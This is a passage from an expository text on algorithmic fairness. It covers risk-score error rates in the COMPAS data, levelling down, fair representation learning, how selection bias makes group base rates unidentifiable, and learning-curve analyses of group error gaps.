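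*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) applies the argument to algorithms. Its main example is Broward County in Florida, the source of the data in the COMPAS dispute, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If a court detains everyone above a single risk threshold, the false positive rate is higher for Black defendants. The model ranks defendants about equally well in both groups, so weaker predictions for Black defendants do not explain the gap. Its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Random guessing would score 0.5.

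They also show that a group's false positive rate can improve while its treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences in Black neighbourhoods, which brings in 500 more people who pose no danger, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 10%, even though the court still detains the same 100 people and 500 more have been charged. The change in who enters the data lowers the error rate without any change in the model.

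The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair. If the predictions are equally accurate and the threshold is the same, a higher rate gives nobody a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. In the example with three ages, an old person in either group has a 70% risk and is flagged. The argument does not cover groups whose scores are miscalibrated or who face a different threshold.

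### Levelling down

In the example with three ages, a developer could equalise the true positive rates by flagging only half of the old people in group A, chosen at random. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 10%. The model would miss 140 more ill people in A, and nobody in B would gain. Researchers call it *levelling down* when a model reaches equality by becoming worse for some people.

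The developer could instead equalize the rates by flagging 350 of the 600 middle-aged people in B, which would raise B's true positive rate to 70%. This would find 140 more ill people but also cause 210 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but not if it is surgery.

In an extreme case of levelling down, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants in Broward County by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving everyone in a group its average score. With a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A court using those scores would have chosen which Black defendants to detain mostly by luck.

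A less wasteful way to equalise the rates is to use two thresholds, 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its argument requires this order.) If 25% is the right threshold, courts would then detain some white defendants who should go free and release some Black defendants who should not. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this harms both communities, because most victims of violent crime know the offender and usually belong to the same community.

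The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that when the spread of risk differs between groups, the decisions with the best consequences do not have equal error rates, except in coincidental cases. It also shows that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are *Pareto dominated*, meaning that another available policy would serve every goal at least as well and some goals better.

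### Removing group information from a model

Some developers try to prevent a gap by hiding each patient's group from the model. With images, leaving the group out of the inputs is not enough. A neural network turns an image into a *representation*, a list of numbers that summarises it, and computes a prediction from that list. Another program can often work out the patient's sex or race from the list, even if nobody trained the network to record it. *Fair representation learning* trains the network so that its representation no longer reveals the group.

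Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that fair representation learning cannot be both *effective* and *harmless* if the training and test data have the same distribution. They call this result the *futility proposition*. The method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the image that helps to predict the outcome in the test data.

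The proof can be illustrated with a program that diagnoses skin lesions from two parts of an image, the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. A well-trained model keeps only information that helps it predict the diagnosis. If the method is effective, ordinary training would have kept skin colour, so skin colour must improve predictions on the training data beyond what the lesion alone allows. If the method is harmless, skin colour must add nothing to the lesion on the test data. The method therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution.

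The proof assumes unlimited data, so it does not rule out a benefit from removing group information in a small sample. Jones and colleagues looked for such a benefit in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and group. When the training and test data came from the same source, removing group information never clearly improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

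The researchers then deliberately damaged one group's training data and tested the models on undamaged data. Removing group information could now help the disadvantaged group, but only when the damage affected the images themselves and the group was easy to recognise from them. It helped little when the researchers had altered the base rates or the labels.

A developer should therefore remove group information only if the link between group and outcome in the training data will disappear when people use the model. To predict that, the developer must already know why the groups differ. The usual test on set-aside records cannot reveal the reason, because those records contain the same link. Jones and colleagues say that an expert in the field has to judge whether a difference is fair, since a disease can really be more common, or look different, in one population.

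Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, examine the cost of removal when base rates differ. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, the model must flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of the other are ill. A model that flags 25% of each must be wrong about at least 15% of each. If it flags 10% of each, it may be right about everyone in the second group, but it must miss at least 30% of the first. In general,

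error rate in one group + error rate in the other ≥ difference between the base rates.

The limit holds however good the features are, and the whole cost can fall on one group.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five standard tabular datasets and on two diagnoses from chest X-rays. To widen the differences in base rates, they deleted half the positives from the group that had fewer. They compared ordinary training with full removal and with a milder method, which makes the representations alike only among people with the same outcome. The table gives the results for a Dutch dataset.

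| | Ordinary training | Group information removed | Removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Gap in rate of positive predictions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gap in equalised odds | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Full removal achieved demographic parity here, but it made the predictions much worse and created a large gap in error rates. The gap in equalised odds grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in three, including both X-ray tasks. In those two, however, a program could still partly recover the patient's sex from the representation. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods, too, reduced the group information without eliminating it.

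The milder method kept the AUC within 0.03 of ordinary training and reduced the gap in equalised odds in six of the seven tasks. It has its own drawback if ill patients in one group tend to be sicker than those in the other, because the network then has to represent mild cases in one group the same way as severe cases in the other.

Parikh and colleagues deleted positives at random from one group, as Blum and Stangl did to model biased data collection. But Parikh and colleagues also deleted them from the test data, so the depleted dataset counted as the truth. Their experiment therefore measures the harm from removing group information if the difference is real. If the test set had been complete, the same deletion would have represented a fault in the data, and the methods might have compared differently.

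### Doubts about the sample, the labels and the causes

All these results assume a representative sample and correct labels, and an audit rarely establishes either. Pfohl and colleagues warn against taking these assumptions for granted. They find that if selection depends on both outcome and group, the best model for the dataset need not satisfy sufficiency or separation in the population.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem with samples, citing a risk tool that courts across the United States adopted after its developers built it from data on 452 defendants in Ohio. They reply that newer tools use much broader data, such as one built from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, and that even an imperfect tool may be better than unaided human judgement. But a larger sample of arrested people still contains only people whom the police chose to arrest. The comparison with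 human judgement is a reason to use a tool, but it does not explain why the tool's error rates differ. The mathematical results show that a gap can arise without biased sampling, but not that any particular gap did.

The labels raise a similar doubt. Broward County's figures of 21% and 12% are rearrest rates, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could raise the 21% without any difference in behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They propose predicting outcomes that are less open to distortion. For violent crime, they cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who found that the racial make-up of the people arrested matches both victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. Because this evidence comes from outside the arrest records, it supports a real difference better than any comparison within them could.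 It does not extend to drug offences, for which they cite evidence that police are substantially more likely to arrest minority offenders than white ones. They also regard loan default as a sound label, but a lender observes it only among the people it lent to.

Errors in the features are easier to correct if the labels are sound. Suppose a Black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but the Black defendant has more arrests for it. A model given each defendant's race can learn that a drug arrest is weaker evidence of future risk for a Black defendant. This is one reason Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose banning group membership as an input.

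The choice of features can also disguise discrimination as a real difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the scores are calibrated. But the bank rejects creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas whom it would have accepted if it had looked at their incomes. The default rates of the postcodes are real, and the bank's model may be the best possible using postcode alone. Defenders of this view therefore have to ask whether the developer left out information that would have separated good risks from bad.

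Tang, London and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They accept that the difference is real but argue that an audit should not stop there. Their example is redlining, the historical American practice that channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods may still have worse schools and dirtier air, so their residents can differ from other people in health or education even if nobody discriminates today. They want auditors to measure these conditions, which they call *social determinants*, before anyone adjusts a model. They note that a city can improve these conditions, unlike a postcode.

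One model of college admissions has a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants live disproportionately in the poor region, but within each region, preparation is unrelated to race. Preparation therefore differs by race in the population as a whole, but only because of where people live. A preference based on race alone would help minority applicants from the rich region and do nothing for non-minority applicants from the poor one.

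Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination has contributed to differences in reoffending, but they argue that this does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate, and that calling a model unfair for detecting a pattern that exists would be misleading. They want to keep the estimate separate from the decision. A court may still choose support over detention for a defendant with a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, and a government may set different thresholds for different groups if it has a good reason.

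This reply is persuasive about what a risk score should measure, provided the sample and the labels are sound. It is weaker as a defence of a single threshold for everyone, because decisions can change the population. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves mention a theoretical model by Hu and Chen (2018), in which an employer sets different hiring thresholds for different groups. This gives members of the under-represented group more reason to invest in training, and eventually the employer no longer needs separate thresholds. In that model the initial difference is real, but it persists partly because employers treat it as fixed.

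## The case that the data alone cannot decide

Biased collection and a real group difference can produce the same dataset. When they do, no analysis of the dataset can show which is the cause, and collecting more records in the same way does not help. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. People who hold this third view argue that a group's true base rate is often not identifiable from training data.

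### One dataset, two populations

Suppose a region has 80,000 people in group A and 20,000 in group B, and a hospital wants to predict who has a disease. Its dataset contains 8,000 people from A, of whom 50% are ill, and 1,000 from B, of whom 20% are ill. The only feature is the result of a quick test. In both groups, the test is positive for 80% of the ill people in the dataset and 20% of the healthy ones. The records from A are a random sample of that group.

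In World 1, the disease is rarer in B than in A, and the dataset contains a random 5% of B's members. In World 2, the disease is equally common in both groups. Healthy members of B come to the hospital for check-ups required by their employers, but many ill members go to local doctors who do not share their records.

| Group B | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the population | 4,000 | 10,000 |
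| Healthy people in the population | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the ill in the dataset | 5% | 2% |
| Share of the healthy in the dataset | 5% | 8% |
| Ill people in the dataset | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy people in the dataset | 800 | 800 |

Suppose also that the test works equally well in both worlds and that, among the ill and among the healthy, chance alone decides who enters the dataset. A record is then just as likely to have any given combination of group, test result and diagnosis in World 1 as in World 2. Every statistic, chart or trained model is calculated from these records, so its results follow the same distribution in both worlds. An auditor using a procedure that correctly finds a real difference 90% of the time in World 1 will therefore also find one, wrongly, 90% of the time in World 2.

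Group counts cannot distinguish the two worlds, because B makes up 20% of the population and 11% of the dataset in both. The counts show that B is under-represented, but not whether its ill members are more under-represented than its healthy ones. At least 200 of B's 20,000 members must be ill and at least 800 healthy, so we can conclude only that B's base rate lies between 1% and 96%.

A larger sample has the same problem. If the hospital collected ten times as many records from B in the same way, it would have 2,000 ill and 8,000 healthy people in either world. The margin of error around the 20% would shrink from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.8, but in World 2 the true figure would still be 50%.

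### The odds identity

The earlier formula for outcome-dependent sampling follows from simple counting. Let N be the number of people in B, π their base rate, s₁ the chance that an ill member enters the dataset and s₀ the chance that a healthy member does. On average the dataset contains Nπs₁ ill people and N(1 − π)s₀ healthy ones. When one divides the first number by the second, N cancels:

odds in the dataset = (s₁ ÷ s₀) × π ÷ (1 − π).

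In World 1, the sampling ratio s₁ ÷ s₀ is 1 and the population odds are 1 to 4. In World 2, the ratio is one quarter and the population odds are 1 to 1. Both give odds of 1 to 4 in the dataset. Many pairs of values fit these odds because the equation has two unknowns, the base rate and the sampling ratio.

| True base rate in B | Population odds | Chance of recording an ill person, relative to a healthy one |
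|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2.25 times as high |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | The same |
| 33% | 1 to 2 | One half |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | One quarter |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | One sixteenth |

Some of these rows are more believable than others. An auditor may find a ratio of one sixteenth far-fetched, and can use such judgements to put bounds on the base rate. But the judgements rest on knowledge of how people use the hospital, which the records do not contain.

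The identity also holds among people with the same features. In the dataset, 320 people from B have a positive test and 160 of them are ill, a risk of 50%. In World 2 the true odds are four times as high, so the true risk is 80%. For people from B with a negative test, the risk is 6% in the dataset, while the true risk in World 2 is 20%. In World 2, a model trained on these records would therefore understate the risk for everyone in B.

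Biased sampling does not distort every comparison. In the dataset, the odds of illness in B are 16 times as high after a positive test as after a negative one. The same is true of the population in both worlds, because the sampling ratio cancels. Medical researchers rely on this in *case-control studies*, which deliberately recruit ill and healthy people at different rates. Such a study can estimate how strongly smoking is associated with a disease, but not how common the disease is. In World 2, the sampling ratio differs between A and B, so it does not cancel when the two groups are compared. The recorded odds of illness are four times as high in A as in B, although the true odds are equal.

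Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove a general version of this result. Without outside data or further assumptions, P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the features, can be recovered from selected data only if selection is independent of the outcome among people with the same features. Their proof for the simplest case also uses two populations. In the first, half of the people are positive, and positives and negatives enter the data at rates α and β. In the second, selection does not depend on the outcome, and the share of positives is α ÷ (α + β). Both populations produce the same data. If α is 2% and β is 8%, the share of positives in the second population is 20%, as in group B.

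An analyst can avoid this result by making more assumptions. The economist James Heckman's 1979 correction for selection assumes linear relations and normal distributions, and its answers depend on those assumptions. Later work such as *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) focuses on cases that researchers can solve only with unbiased data from outside the study.

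### Which audit results stay correct

Suppose a model flags everyone with a positive test. An auditor who has only the dataset would get the figures in the first two columns of this table.

| | Group A | Group B, dataset and World 1 | Group B, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |
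| Rate of positive predictions | 50% | 32% | 50% |

The auditor would find a 30-point gap in positive predictive value, which is real in World 1 but an artifact of sampling in World 2. The error rates are correct in both worlds because, as in Blum and Stangl's proof, randomly losing ill or healthy people from the data does not change them. Positive predictive value depends on the ratio of ill to healthy people in the data, so it changes when the two groups are sampled at different rates.

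Selection on features has nearly the opposite effect. In the earlier example with three ages, group B had 200 young, 600 middle-aged and 200 old people, and the model had a true positive rate of 35% for them. If a clinic recorded only half of the middle-aged people, the true positive rate in its data would be 50%, although the risk at each age would be unchanged. A model that gives everyone the true risk for their features stays calibrated under this kind of selection. A cruder model that gives a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old the same score despite their different risks may lose calibration, because a change in the mix of ages changes the average risk at that score.

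| What selection depends on within a group | Error rates in the dataset | Calibration in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform under-sampling) | Correct | Correct |
| The outcome only | Correct | Wrong |
| Features the model uses | Usually wrong | Correct if scores equal the true risk given those features |
| Outcome and features together | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |

An auditor who does not know how selection worked does not know which row applies, and so cannot tell which results to trust.

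Pfohl and colleagues studied how the best possible model performs when developers train it on selected data and then use it on the whole population. In one simulation, 80% of positives and 40% of negatives entered the data in both groups. By the odds identity, a person with a true risk of 50% gets a score of about 67%. This score is too high, but the error is the same in both groups, so two people with the same score still have the same true risk, whichever group they belong to.

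In another of their simulations, the data included 80% of negatives from each group, but only 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other. A person with a true risk of 50% then gets a score of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The same score therefore corresponds to different true risks in the two groups, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the developers' data. Selection in World 2 also depends on both outcome and group. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that group comparisons, and the more refined statistical tests they propose, may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about selection.

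### The cost of a wrong guess

If the hospital believes it is in World 2, it can repair the dataset by counting every ill person from B four times. The 200 ill people then count as much as the 800 healthy ones, and the base rate becomes 50%. The model's estimate for someone in B with a positive test rises from 50% to 80%, which is correct in World 2. In World 1, the original base rate of 20% was already correct, so the same weights would make it wrong.

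Suppose that a treatment is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 60%.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Correct: nobody in B gets the treatment | 10,000 people with an 80% risk go without it, 8,000 of them ill |
| Ill people in B count four times | 6,400 people with a 50% risk get it, 3,200 of them healthy | Correct: 10,000 people with an 80% risk get it |

The usual calibration test would not reveal whether we had wrongly reweighted data that reflects a real group difference or failed to reweight data from biased sampling. In both cases, the unweighted model is well calibrated on unweighted test records, and the weighted model is well calibrated on weighted ones. Training under equal opportunity still requires a guess about whether the groups really differ, because Blum and Stangl's guarantee assumes equal base rates.

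The cause of a gap also affects how people judge it. Participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) found disparities more acceptable when they attributed them to task difficulty than to biased or unbalanced data collection. They might therefore tolerate the 30-point gap in World 1 but object to the same audit result in World 2.

### Missing outcomes

With selective labels, developers may still have everyone's features, which narrows the possibilities but may still leave more than one. Suppose the hospital learns that 10,000 of B's 20,000 members have a positive test. This rules out World 1, where only 6,400 would test positive, but is consistent with World 2.

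Another explanation fits equally well. The hospital may have diagnosed 3.2% of the people with a positive test and 6.8% of those with a negative one, choosing them at random within each set. The diagnosed people would then be representative of everyone with the same test result. Half of the 10,000 people with a positive test would be ill, as would 5.9% of the 10,000 with a negative test. The base rate would be 28%, compared with 50% in World 2.

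Statisticians call outcomes *missing at random* if, as in this explanation, the chance that one is missing depends only on recorded information such as the test result. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the chance also depends on the missing value itself, as in World 2. The observed data cannot, in general, distinguish the two. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for every model in which values are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well.

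The proof splits a model of incomplete data into three parts:

- how often each pattern of missing values occurs;
- how the recorded values are distributed within each pattern;
- how the missing values are distributed, given the pattern and the recorded values.

To measure how well the model fits, a statistician adds up the probabilities of all the values that the missing entries could have taken. The last part of the model gives the distribution of those values for people with the same recorded values and the same pattern of missing entries. Its probabilities always add up to one, so it has no effect on the fit. The statistician can therefore replace it with a version in which people with the same recorded values have the same distribution of missing values, whatever their pattern. Under the new model, the data are missing at random, and the fit is unchanged.

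A statistical test can still favour one explanation if the analyst first restricts the models, for instance to those with a certain mathematical form. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the restriction, which the analyst cannot fully check against the observed data.

Their example is a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the 1990 vote on independence from Yugoslavia (the paper gives the year as 1991). Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would attend the vote. Abstentions counted as votes against, so the share that mattered was those who would attend and vote yes. That share was 69.4% if every missing answer was a no and 90.4% if every one was a yes. An earlier analysis with nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%.

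Four of the nine models matched the observed answers perfectly, although they made different assumptions about the missing ones. When Molenberghs and colleagues replaced each with its missing-at-random counterpart, all four counterparts gave 89.2%, compared with the actual result of 88.5%. They take this as support for using missing at random as the main assumption, but one success does not show that it would hold for data from a hospital or a bank. They also learned which estimate was close from the vote itself, not from the survey.

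### "No fair lunch"

The same ambiguity affects labels and the appearance of a disease. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways groups can differ in a medical dataset. They can differ in how common the disease is (*prevalence disparities*), how it looks (*presentation disparities*), and how doctors or software label it (*annotation disparities*). For each, the paper gives one example in which a model should use the difference and one in which it should not.

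| Disparity | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the recorded rate of disease by race |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages |
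| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software labels scans from written reports, and is less accurate in some languages |

The two examples in each row have causal structures that observational data alone cannot distinguish, but they need different treatment. A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should use signs of age, and hiding them would make it worse. For the skin clinics, developers could rebalance the data or remove signs of race from the model. For the software labels, they may have to relabel the scans. For the ultrasound scans, Jones and colleagues doubt there is any general remedy except better data.

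The name "no fair lunch" alludes to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method is best for every problem. Jones and colleagues argue that any training dataset has opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well, and that a remedy suited to one may be wrong for another. Every fairness metric and correction method therefore relies on causal assumptions, whether or not its users state them.

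Labelling errors can also produce group B's records in the hospital example. Suppose the 1,000 people in the dataset are a random 5% of B and half of them are ill, but doctors diagnose only 200 of those 500. The doctors miss 90 ill people with a positive test and 210 with a negative one, and record all 300 as healthy. If 70 of the 500 truly healthy people also have a positive test, the records are identical to those in Worlds 1 and 2. The next table compares all the explanations so far for the model that flags everyone with a positive test.

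| Explanation of B's records | True base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer (World 1) | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Ill people are scarcer in the data (World 2) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The hospital chose whom to diagnose by test result | 28% | 89% | 35% | 50% |
| Doctors missed most of the ill people | 50% | 50% | 14% | 78% |

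So even the error rates, which are correct in Worlds 1 and 2, can be wrong. If doctors missed most of the ill people, the model finds only half of the people who are ill, while the audit gives a true positive rate of 80%.

Jones and Glocker restate the argument with a formal criterion for images. They call a dataset unbiased if the parts of an image that reveal the patient's group do not help predict the label once the parts that the disease affects are known. A dataset can fail this criterion because the disease is related to group, as Alzheimer's disease is to age, or because groups have unequal access to a clinic. Failure shows that group helps predict the label in the dataset, but not whether it will do so in the same way where doctors use the model.

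The medical pairs are illustrations, not experiments, and a doctor could tell most of them apart immediately. For example, decades of research show that Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age. This fits the argument, since the deciding knowledge comes from medicine and not from the images, but it also means that the ambiguity is a smaller obstacle for well-studied diseases. Jones and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb: a difference is probably unfair if one would not expect it in an unbiased setting where the model is used. This helps with a faulty labelling policy, but less with a disease that poverty makes more common, because the difference may persist for decades and still be unjust.

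### Two worldviews

If the dataset cannot settle the cause, people who build or audit models have to assume something about it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two common assumptions about how the qualities a decision ought to depend on, such as a student's ability, relate to the available measurements, such as test scores. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements match the qualities closely. Under "we're all equal", the assumption behind Blum and Stangl's guarantee, the groups are alike in the qualities, so a gap in the measurements comes from how people took the measurements. Someone who treats the hospital's records as accurate would choose World 1, and someone who assumes that the groups are alike would choose World 2.

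Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of decision rule. If the measurements are accurate, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores similarly. If the groups are equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving them similar decisions overall. Each rule can fail under the other assumption, and both can fail if one group really is better prepared but the test exaggerates its lead. Similar decisions for both groups would then disadvantage the better-prepared group, while decisions based on the scores would disadvantage the other.

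The truth may also lie between the two worldviews. In the hospital example, B's base rate could be 33%, with ill members half as likely as healthy ones to enter the dataset. The correct weight for ill people would then be two, and both the unweighted model and the one with weights of four would be wrong.

"We're all equal" can also express a moral choice. A college may accept that applicants from poor districts are less prepared, but decide not to hold the quality of their schools against them. Friedler and colleagues treat this choice as mathematically equivalent to the factual claim. But while a complete count of the ill people in B would settle whether the hospital is in World 1 or World 2, no count could tell a college whether it ought to disregard the effects of bad schools.

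### What analysts know about collection

One objection is that auditors usually know more than these examples assume. They often know how the data were collected. If the hospital knew that it had recorded 2% of B's ill members and 8% of the healthy ones, it could solve the odds identity for the base rate. Researchers who run a case-control study choose the sampling rates themselves. By Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem, analysts can estimate risk even without the rates if they know that selection depended only on recorded features.

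The objection is correct about planned samples, but most training data are by-products of other activities. A hospital may know that it recorded everyone who came without knowing what share of the region's ill people came. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a survey in which people with higher incomes are more willing to report them. The researchers know exactly how they ran the survey but may be unable to find out how willingness varies with income. Knowledge of the collection process also comes from outside the records, so an analyst who relies on it accepts that the records were not enough.

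Analysts can misjudge how data were selected, even when the data are public and heavily studied. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, examined the dataset behind the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had collected the scores of defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, with arrest records up to the end of March 2016. To measure reoffending within two years, ProPublica should have left out everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, but it left out only those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had.

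The result was outcome-dependent sampling. The dataset had 3,251 reoffenders where it should have had 2,253, alongside 3,963 people who had not reoffended. This raised the odds of reoffending in the data by 44%, from 0.57 to 0.82, and the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The positive predictive value rose from 52% to 61%. The false positive rate did not change from 32.3%, as the odds identity implies. The false negative rate barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. The error therefore did not affect ProPublica's main finding, that the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

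Barenstein describes this as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers had generally used it as they found it, and both the developer of COMPAS and a group of criminal justice specialists had published analyses without noticing the error. A simple chart of assessment dates revealed it by showing that everyone in the file assessed after 1 April 2014 had reoffended. Barenstein could correct the dataset because it included those dates and he knew when ProPublica's arrest records ended. The hospital's records contain no comparable information about the ill people who went to another doctor.

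## Whether adding people from the group closes the gap

An auditor who cannot find out how a dataset was collected can still train the same kind of model on more and more records from the group and measure the gap each time. The gap should keep shrinking if the model does badly on the group because it has too few examples, but should level off if the gap comes from a real difference in the population. The auditor can also run the experiment in reverse by deleting records that the developers already have.

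Researchers have tried adding people from the group to training data on income, skin lesions, chest X-rays and faces. The gap sometimes shrank as records were added, sometimes hardly changed, and sometimes grew.

### Three parts of a group's error

More data reduces some kinds of error but not others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. A thought experiment illustrates them: the same training program runs on a hundred different random samples of 1,000 people and produces a hundred slightly different models.

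- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded features would make.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because single models depart from the majority vote of the hundred.
- *Bias*, which is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error that arises because the majority vote itself differs from the best possible prediction.

Suppose 30% of the patients with a particular set of features are ill. The best prediction for all of them is "healthy", which is wrong 30% of the time. If 80 of the 100 models predict "healthy" and 20 predict "ill", the average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, so disagreement between the models adds 8 percentage points. More records would bring the models closer together and remove most of those 8 points, but not the other 30.

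Now suppose that the true relation is curved but the program can fit only straight lines, so 80 of the models predict "ill". The average error is then 62%. More records would raise it towards 70%, because even more of the models would make that wrong prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, weighted if the predictions are yes or no. The remedy depends on which difference is largest. A more flexible model reduces bias, more records reduce variance, and only new features, such as a blood test, reduce noise. If the groups differ in noise and no new features are available, a developer can close the gap only by using predictions worse than the best possible ones, as in levelling down.

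Developers can estimate variance by training on many random subsets of their data. Noise is much harder to estimate, because developers would need many people with identical features to see how often their outcomes differ. Chen and colleagues therefore look at how the error changes as the dataset grows.

### Reading a learning curve

A *learning curve* plots a model's error against the number of training records. Chen and colleagues assume that, beyond a certain size, each group's curve has the form

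error for the group = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records from the group. The constants α and β determine how far and how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law adds a term for records from other groups. The floor consists of the noise plus any bias that this type of model cannot lose.

In an invented example, a model trained on 10,000 records from group A and 100 from group B is wrong about 11% of A's members and 20% of B's. The table shows two possible curves for B's error, where n is the number of records from B. The first is 10% + 1/√n, which has a floor of 10%. The second is 16% + 0.4/√n, which has a floor of 16%.

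| Records from B | Error in B, floor of 10% | Gap to A | Error in B, floor of 16% | Gap to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 9 points | 20% | 9 points |
| 400 | 15% | 4 points | 18% | 7 points |
| 2,500 | 12% | 1 point | 16.8% | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | None | 16.4% | 5.4 points |

With 100 records, the two cases are indistinguishable. With 10,000, the gap has disappeared in one case but is still more than 5 points in the other.

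A developer with only 400 records must extrapolate, which is risky. On the second curve, the error falls from 20% to 18% between 100 and 400 records. A curve with no floor can pass through the same two points, but it gives an error of 14.1% at 10,000 records, compared with 16.4% on the second curve. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is often hard to estimate because the falling part of the curve tends to dominate at practical sample sizes.

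They applied the method to the American income dataset, using a model that predicted who earns more than $50,000 without being given each person's sex. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. When the number of training records rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap in these rates fell by 40%. The fitted curves implied that sample size explained only part of the difference. With unlimited data, about 4 points of this gap would remain, along with a gap of about 8 points in the false positive rate, which was higher for men.

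One of their estimates put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The difference is partly due to base rates. Only 11% of the women in the data are high earners, so even a model that predicts a low income for every woman is wrong about only 11% of them.

Chen and colleagues also examined which people accounted for the remaining gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the recorded features explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help more than adding records of more women.

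Two other tests had different results. For a model that predicted book review ratings, the curves suggested that more reviews of authors of the less represented gender could close the gap completely. For a model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, errors fell in every ethnic group as the data grew, but only some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2018 that extra samples are often enough to make a model fairer, but more recent experiments are less encouraging.

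### Deleting a group from the training data

Ceccon and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse, deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. They repeated each experiment ten times on seven datasets, one of which they used for two comparisons. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

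| Prediction and groups | Nothing deleted | 80% deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| High income, married and unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Low violent crime, communities by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
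| Good credit, people over 25 and younger people | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
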